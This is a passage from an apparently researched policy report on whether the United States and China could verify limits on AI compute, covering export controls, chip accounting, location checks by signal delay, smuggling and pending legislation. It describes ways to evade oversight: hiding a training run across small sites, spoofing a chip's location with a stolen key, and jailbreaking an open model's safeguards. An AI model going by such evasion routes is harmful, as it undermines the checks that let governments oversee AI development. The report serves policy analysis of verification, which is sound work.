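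Rules on data centres have mostly required reporting. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed used earlier. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the order showed that such reporting is feasible, though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

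Electricity use is easy to detect and measure, because power lines and substations are visible and utilities already meter large customers. But electricity has thousands of suppliers and many other uses, and a meter reading doesn't show whether a data centre is running an AI model or a climate simulation. A limit in megawatts would also allow more computing as chips became more efficient. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so a data centre that replaced its chips could do much more computing with the same amount of power. Power use is therefore better suited to checking declarations than to setting limits.

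Rented computing is in one way the easiest input to withhold, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, while a chip that has left the country is very hard to get back. Cloud companies also keep billing records of who rented which chips, for how long and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as ready to use now. But a customer can split a job among several companies, none of which sees the whole job.

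Until recently, American export rules covered the chips themselves but left Chinese firms free to rent them abroad. The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

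### Data, algorithms, people and weights

The remaining inputs are mostly information, which anyone who has it can copy, so a government cannot withhold a method once researchers have published it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, as a sign of what to expect from rules on algorithms.

Data is a little easier to withhold, since companies can keep their own collections private. But much of it comes from the open internet, and a rival can also collect data from a finished model. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chan notes that American companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through networks of disguised accounts. Both countries restrict exports of some sensitive data, mainly for privacy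 and national security, but those rules hardly limit AI training.

Skilled people are visible up to a point, because they publish papers and have employers. Governments can also refuse visas, and since 2022 American rules have restricted US citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. But talent is hard to quantify, because one exceptional researcher may matter more than a hundred ordinary ones, and measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. Freedom of association and movement also limits what a democracy can do. The United States would achieve little by withholding talent from China, since by Chan's account Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022.

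Trained weights have few suppliers, because few organisations can make frontier models, but they are hard to see and count. An American rule would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect.

The last four rows of the table give Sastry and colleagues' ratings. The first six give ratings for each stage of the compute chain on the same tests, based on the evidence above.

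| Input | Can it be seen? | Can it be withheld? | Can it be counted? | Few suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | High | High | High | High (one) |
| HBM and advanced packaging | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Finished AI chips | Medium | High | High | High |
| Large data centres | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Electricity | High | Medium | High, but not AI's part of it | Low |
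| Rented computing | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained weights | Low | Medium | Low | High |

EUV machines score best but are furthest removed from what governments worry about. A country could keep every promise about the machines and still train a forbidden model on chips it already has. Trained weights are closest to the danger but score far worse. Chips and large data centres fall between the two on both counts, which is largely why most proposals choose them.

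### At the factory, at sale or in use

Governments could apply a rule to a chip when a factory makes it, when somebody sells it, or while it is running.

A rule at the factory would cover every new chip by regulating only a few companies. The simplest version, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, would have the factory give each chip a number and enter it in an international register. A more ambitious version would require designers to build in a meter that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters of this kind, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari thinks a determined owner could easily tamper with them. No working prototype of a secure meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

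A factory rule does not cover chips already in use. This gap matters less each year, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, chips made before the rule would make up about 40% of the world's AI compute after one year and 16% after two. But there would still be millions of them, and a cheater would need only a fraction of them.

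The existing rules apply at the point of sale, and governments and companies already know how to handle export licences. Ansari observes that these licences rely on many assumptions that nobody can currently verify about who uses a chip after the sale, whether a buyer in a third country passes it on, and whether the intended target rents the same computing power elsewhere. Export licences also don't restrict chips that a country makes for itself, so American licences have no effect on an Ascend chip that Huawei sells to a customer in Shenzhen.

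Only a rule on how chips are used can separate a forbidden training run from permitted work. Such a rule would also cover old, domestically made and smuggled chips, provided that inspectors knew where they were. Rules on chip manufacture and sale can help inspectors find them. A training cap therefore needs both a count of chips at manufacture or sale and a check in the data centre, though the check places a far greater burden on the host than the count does.

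### Imposed controls and agreed controls

Some American analysts would use these control points against China and reject any shared regime. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people for as long as their lead in those inputs lasts. They put that at five to ten years and think strict enforcement could achieve the longer figure. (By their own account, an AI model largely wrote the section in which this estimate appears.)

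Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. This objection is strong against rules about how people use a model, but weaker against a cap on large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Their own plan relies on officials tracking chips well enough to keep them out of China.

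Imposed and agreed controls may cover the same chips but serve different purposes. Export controls, which are imposed, are meant to keep the United States ahead, so they place no limit on what American companies train. That exemption fits the aim of stopping a rival from getting better AI. But it is a large gap if the danger is that somebody builds a system nobody can control, because the United States has 72% of the compute.

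The test of whether an input can be withheld also means something different under an agreement. With export controls, Washington withholds chips from China, with help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An agreement would require each government to withhold computing power from its own companies, without a foreign monopoly to do it for them. The American government would have to tell Google or OpenAI to stop a training run, which an export licence gives it no power to do.

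Export controls also cannot enforce a cap on China from outside, because China has enough chips to break it. Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill eight clusters of 100,000, and one such cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. That output is much smaller than Nvidia's, which matters in a race between the two countries but does not stop China from exceeding a cap. Keeping China's developers below the limit would require China's consent or much more drastic measures than export controls.

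The two kinds of control also interfere with each other. While export controls are in force, a Chinese company that holds smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them, but an agreement would require the company to declare them. Chan adds that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but pushed Beijing to build its own complete chip industry, which may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. If Beijing succeeds, the supply chain will no longer run through a few companies in countries friendly to Washington, and a shared regime will have to monitor more factories.

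Export controls might still help bring about an agreement, since Washington could offer to relax them in return for compliance. The offer could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Beijing has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it evidently values them less than its own companies do. It might instead want newer chips or chipmaking machines, which Washington is least willing to sell.

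### What inspection would cost each country

How much a country loses by opening an input to inspectors depends on what they would learn and which country is ahead, so the loss differs between the United States and China.

China would risk revealing valuable secrets by opening its chip factories to inspectors. A visitor to SMIC or CXMT would see how many good chips come off each wafer, how the engineers work around the lack of EUV machines and which foreign parts they still need. American officials would want this information to tighten export controls. China would probably want a promise that they would not use it that way, but would have almost no way to check that they kept it. The United States would risk less, because the most important secrets belong to ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers. Those companies' home governments would have to consent, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan would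 complicate any arrangement that put international inspectors in TSMC's factories there.

A count of chips would reveal little new about the United States. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are public companies, and Epoch AI already estimates chip sales from financial reports and company statements. China would give up more, since an honest count would reveal smuggled chips and perhaps the routes they took. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would make disclosure less damaging for China, but the United States would be forgiving breaches of its own law.

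Controlling data centres would shift the burden towards the United States. It has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so far more of its industry would have to admit inspectors, and many of its sites hold the secret weights of leading models. China has fewer chips to inspect, but outsiders know so little about them that the United States would learn more from each visit than China would from visiting a well-documented American site.

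Power readings are probably the least sensitive data for either side to share, since they reveal roughly how large a site is and when it is busy, but little about the work done there. Records of rented computing are more sensitive because they name customers. Sharing them would mostly hurt the large American cloud companies, whose foreign clients might leave if Chinese officials could see their names. A neutral body would reduce the problem if it saw the names itself and passed on only how much computing each customer used.

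The United States would lose the most from inspections of training methods and closed weights, because American companies have the strongest models. Several Chinese developers already publish their weights, so they would lose little by showing them to an inspector, but this doesn't apply to their training data and code. A ban on some research might require lists of researchers, which would be risky for both countries because either could use the other's list for recruiting or espionage.

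## Would control of chips and data centres still work as AI gets cheaper to build?

Control of chips and data centres works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of both. At present, the first developer to train a model with some new ability needs a lot, but those who follow need less, because the computing required for the same ability falls each year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that rules based on compute would eventually become infeasible if this trend went on unchecked, for instance once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett works at MIRI, which supports such rules.

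### How fast training gets cheaper

Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. With g = 3, an ability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach this year takes 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

Nobody knows g well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that g is between 2 and 50. Several other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, but it measures how quickly developers catch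 up with a level of capability that somebody has already reached.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the usual method. An analyst picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fits a line through them, often using only a handful of models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 244-million-fold.

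### How a fixed threshold ages

To hold ability constant, a cap has to fall by a factor of g^t after t years. If g = 3, the cap has to fall 243-fold in five years, so the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation across Epoch AI's range. Its last column shows how long it would take before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP today.

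| g | Fall needed in five years | A 10^24 cap after five years | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32-fold | 3 × 10^22 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 243-fold | 4 × 10^21 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 100,000-fold | 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 50 | About 310-million-fold | 3 × 10^15 | 1.2 |

In the bottom row, the cap ends up at a few seconds' work for one H100, which mostly suggests that a rate of 50 could not last five years. Even without that row, a negotiator can't tell whether a cap will stay useful for two years or six.

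Revising the thresholds, which the draft treaty provides for, can keep a cap useful for some years but not indefinitely. Lowering the cap achieves little unless the limit on unmonitored chips falls as well. At the start, an unmonitored site with 16 H100s would need four years to complete a run at the original cap. After five years at g = 3, the same site could complete a run at the new, lower cap in six days, and a single H100 could do it in about three months. To restore the four-year margin, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one, which would bring gaming computers under the regime.

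Even a compute cap that nobody revises would delay AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches 100 times today's level in about 1.7 years. If a cap froze runs at today's size, efficiency alone would take 4.2 years to produce the same gain, a delay of two and a half years. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a year, the delay would be only about ten months.

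These figures assume that g stays the same under a treaty, but it might fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM in training runs of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware brought over the same period. If the biggest gains appear only in big runs, limiting the size of runs would also block some of the algorithmic progress that would make the limit less effective.

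It would be risky to rely on this. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a million times below the draft's cap, and when the researchers extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would still allow, they found very large gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit huge runs because they were working with huge runs. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs, and so might an AI system doing research on a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI also suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured progress, and nobody has shown how far gains from data depend on scale.

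The draft treaty's research bans are meant to slow this erosion, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation further reduces the compute needed to catch up. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's ability while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The savings for broad ability are probably smaller. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Small models also lose a good deal of ability. On a test of hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

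A rule on training FLOP would catch little distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. By the usual rules of thumb, generating that much text and training the 32-billion-weight model on it would take about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty starts to monitor training.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserts that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, a strong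 open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that good work on data, algorithms and scale contributed much more. If that is right, cutting Chinese companies off from American models' answers would slow them less than Washington hopes.

Distillation needs a teacher model, though. It spreads an ability cheaply once somebody has paid to develop it, but it is much less useful for surpassing the best existing model. A cap that prevented stronger teachers would therefore hold back the student models too. A company can also keep its strongest model private so that outsiders can't collect its answers.

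### More computing for each answer

Developers can improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each question. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Epoch AI estimates that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved results roughly as much as ten times more training compute would have. Training compute has therefore become a less reliable guide to ability. For example, OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

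*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing legal regimes that use compute thresholds and found that they attach duties only to training compute, not to inference. Ansari reports that the AI researcher Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can make a model ten times cheaper to run by spending ten to a hundred times more on training it. If the trade-off also works in reverse, and a treaty cut a developer's training budget by a factor of ten to a hundred, the developer could make up for it by using about ten times more computing on each answer.

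The best reply to the objection is that the extra computing still has to run on chips. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Using AI on a large scale also takes data centres full of chips.

But the number of chips needed for such work is falling. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A limit in H100-equivalents on how much AI a country could run would also become less restrictive over time, though more slowly than a limit on training would under the faster estimates of training efficiency gains.

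### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of data, so they need fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while before the sites average their changes. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this could in theory cut the required connection speed to that of a home internet line.

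Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated a developer that hides a training run by using only sites below the draft treaty's chip limit. Exceeding the draft's cap this way would take a couple of million dollars of hardware, but the cost rises to tens of millions at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and several billion at 10^26. The results also worsen with scale, and at 10^26 the simulated model is only about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a low cap but a much smaller one for a high cap, at least with current methods. Rahman mostly assumes that these methods perform worse beyond the scales tested so far, so the true costs could be lower.

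Splitting a training run across many small sites weakens control of data centres much more than control of chips. It also increases the number of chips the run needs, because the sites waste part of their work. An inspector who visits only large buildings might miss the run, but a reliable count of chips would still show that thousands were missing.

### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls cannot recall a model once its weights are public, a weakness that Bremmer and Suleyman conceded in 2023. *The AI power paradox* predicted that open versions would follow the leading companies' models by two or three years, but the gap is now a matter of months.

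According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of sixteen H100s, so anyone could run such a model on the largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

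The takedown orders that *The AI power paradox* proposes can't remove copies that people have already saved. The essay also proposes that Washington and Beijing work together to build safety limits into open models, but anyone with the weights can often reverse such limits easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights.

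### How many months a restriction buys

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open-weight model trailed by looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May.

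The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026. Earlier that year, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The true gap may be wider than these figures. Raschka's method counts from the day a closed model became public, but companies may have had equally strong private models before then. Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on tests with private questions as on public tests.

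How much time a restriction gains depends on whom it binds. If one company holds back a model while everybody else carries on, the delay lasts roughly as long as competitors take to catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, to selected defenders. The delay was short, but defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within about five months the Chinese company Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

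A limit on American training alone would achieve about as little. The strongest open-weight models come from China. At the current pace, their developers would match today's best public American models in about three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity, and then surpass them.

A limit that bound both countries would stop the followers as well as the leaders. The lag would then determine only how soon everyone could download a model close to the best one that existed when the limit took effect. Progress beyond that point would depend on g and on how many chips a cheat could hide. If g is near the low end of the estimates, a restriction on frontier training could delay that progress by years instead of months. This is the strongest technical argument for a joint regime over a unilateral pause.

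### Which dangers stay within reach

Supporters of compute controls argue that new abilities appear first in the largest runs, so limiting those runs delays the abilities. The evidence mostly supports this. Epoch AI finds that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of it. Even efficient developers need chips for experiments, which use more compute than final training runs. But GPT-5 and Kimi K3 show that the largest run does not always produce the best model. Limiting a company's total number of chips would therefore probably delay new abilities more reliably than limiting the size of a single run.

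*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford study, includes fast algorithmic progress and training spread across many sites among its pessimistic assumptions. It still concludes that compute will remain useful to control, because AI always has to run on some hardware. This is a good answer to the claim that inspectors will have nothing left to check, but it does not show that a given number of FLOP will keep indicating the same level of danger. The study's assumptions also imply that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

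Controls on chips and data centres can plausibly delay the dangers that need a great deal of computing, such as a race to train systems well beyond today's. Another such danger is AI research by huge numbers of AI agents, which the controls can delay only if inspectors check inference as well as training. Even then, a smaller number of agents could find ways to train AI with less computing.

Controls on chips and data centres can't stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded model. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000, which buys very little computing. To counter this danger, governments have to rely on better defences, rules about publishing weights, and whatever delay they can arrange before a comparable model is public.

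A dangerous model that somebody has trained but not released is an intermediate case. Its owner could promise to delete it, but Barnett points out that other states could not verify that every copy was gone, so they would have to monitor any cluster able to run it, including small ones. A cap on training is much easier to enforce, but only if it takes effect before anyone trains the model.

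## Can each side know how many AI chips the other has, and where they are?

If the United States and China capped AI training, each would need a reliable count of the other's AI chips. The United States does not have a reliable count of China's, partly because of smuggling. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end. An agreement could make the count of new chips much more accurate, because inspectors could enter factories and data centres, but it would help less with chips that already exist.

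*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because these may be hard to detect.

### A balance sheet for chips

The method resembles the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium. It has six steps:

1. Inspectors count the working chips that leave each factory. Counting wafers is not enough, because some chips on every wafer are faulty. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each. It gets 420,000 working chips if 70% are good and 450,000 if 75% are, so by understating that rate by five points it could hide 30,000 chips. Inspectors would have to watch the final testing and the scrapping of rejects.
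2. The factory gives each chip an identity. A printed serial number is easy to alter, so the chip would also hold a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can then send it a random message, and only a chip with the right key can return the correct signature.
3. Owners report every sale and move to a register. If buyer and seller both have to report, a transfer that only one of them mentions will stand out.
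4. Inspectors visit declared sites and compare the chips there with the register. They don't need to check every chip. If 2% of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
5. Inspectors confirm that scrapped chips are really scrap. If 3% of a country's million chips fail each year, its owners will write off 30,000 annually, and some of those could be working chips on their way to a secret site.
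6. Both sides reconcile the totals.

The table shows an invented example for one country over one year.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| On hand at the start | 800,000 |
| Made at home | + 150,000 |
| Imported | + 120,000 |
| Exported | − 40,000 |
| Confirmed destroyed | − 30,000 |
| Should be on hand | 1,000,000 |
| Inspectors can account for | 980,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 20,000 |

A gap of 20,000 chips does not prove a violation, because owners may have filed reports late or thrown out dead chips without telling anyone. Chips that never entered the register are more worrying. If a factory secretly makes an extra 20,000, they leave no gap, and no sample of registered chips will reveal them. The count at the factory therefore matters more than any later step.

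### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately if they were willing to give each other access. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They could also seal the racks so that opening one breaks its seal.

A determined owner can defeat a seal or a camera, but usually not without leaving a trace. Nuclear inspectors rely on equipment that shows tampering rather than equipment that is tamper-proof, and Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware too.

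Routine repairs would complicate tracking chips with seals. At a site with 50,000 chips and a 3% annual failure rate, technicians would replace about four chips a day, breaking a seal each time. Someone would have to match each broken seal to a dead chip and a registered replacement.

The sampling in step 4 works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will ask to see. Inspectors would also need to visit several sites at nearly the same time, or the owner could truck the same chips from one site to the next.

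### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification by timing requires no visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If the reply takes T milliseconds, then

distance ≤ 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T km.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 400 km away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in mainland China. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. (Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light does in fibre. A cautious verifier would allow for a radio link and raise the limit to 600 km, which still excludes China.)

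A slow reply proves much less. If a congested network makes a chip in Kuala Lumpur take 25 milliseconds to answer, the delay can't rule out that the chip is in China. An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. An unplugged chip doesn't reply at all. The rules would therefore have to treat a slow or silent chip as missing until somebody checks in person.

Scher and Thiergart identify theft of a chip's key as the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Singapore, which would answer the server while the chip ran in China.

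Tim Fist, a former engineer, expects the method to show which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to only about 0.3 milliseconds of round-trip delay, so that accuracy would require servers close to the chips and very steady networks.

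Knowing which country a chip is in is often enough for export controls, which are concerned with whether a chip sold to Malaysia, for example, has ended up in China. A US-China agreement would need a more precise location, because most Chinese chips would be in China legally and inspectors would want to know whether they were in the declared building. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 3,200 square kilometres, enough for a large city and all its data centres. Timing could still detect a long move between visits, such as from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, but inspectors would need seals, cameras and their own count of the chips to detect a move across town.

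Timing has one clear advantage, which is that it may reveal only a chip's general location. An inspector in the building sees far more.

### What one-sided tracking has missed

The United States has been trying since 2022 to keep its best AI chips out of China without China's cooperation, with poor results. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

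In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's report on an NBC story. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so that sum would have bought at most 80,000. If the charges are true, this one scheme may have moved enough chips to do as much computation in six months as the largest training runs of 2025 used.

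Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in spring 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Chinese companies can also use American chips without moving them, by renting them abroad. A location check would not detect this, because a rented chip in Malaysia would be where it is supposed to be. The rule that the Commerce Department announced in November now requires a US licence when an overseas data centre supplies firms headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centres already above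 that limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. A chip's points are its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. In 180 days, that many could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times the draft treaty's cap but half the EU's threshold.

The same article reports that Nvidia has also begun requiring neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing, to hand over their customer lists before it allocates any chips to them. A shared chip account would similarly need to record where each chip is and who uses it.

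Smuggled chips are hard to track under export controls because American officials can't enter Chinese data centres to look for them. Inspectors could do so under an agreement, so the smuggling record is only weak evidence that an agreed count would fail. It is much stronger evidence against a count that relies on sales records alone, which could miss hundreds of thousands of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

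Congress is close to requiring some tracking of exported chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The first version would have required chipmakers to build in location verification before export. It did not cover consumer hardware or require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

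The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, but the department could choose which kind. The options include location signals and on-site audits. A statement from the company would also qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

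In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the Act requires audits to be "periodic" but not random, so an owner could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because predictable audits would defeat the sampling described above. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the rules.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the bill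 that day, so the tracking requirements were not law.

Even if the Act passes, it will give a US-China regime only part of a chip register, because it applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI compute, or chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

### Nvidia's position and its software

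The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America, which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

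Supporters have other evidence that the technology works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to locate its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Trade associations want the technology validated on a global scale first. The Action Fund answers that nobody can do that without deploying it. (Some supporters have money at stake as well. Sputnik's report names three companies that endorsed the Act in a letter to Congress, all of which develop location technology.)

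Nvidia has since announced its own tracking requirement. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it has not said when the requirement starts. The software uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably about 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates will be 23 million H100-equivalents.

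This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. A neocloud that wants to keep Nvidia's goodwill will leave the software running, but a government hiding a training run controls the servers the software runs on and could try to falsify its reports. Scher and Thiergart think on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering before they can be relied on.

### China's objection to tracking

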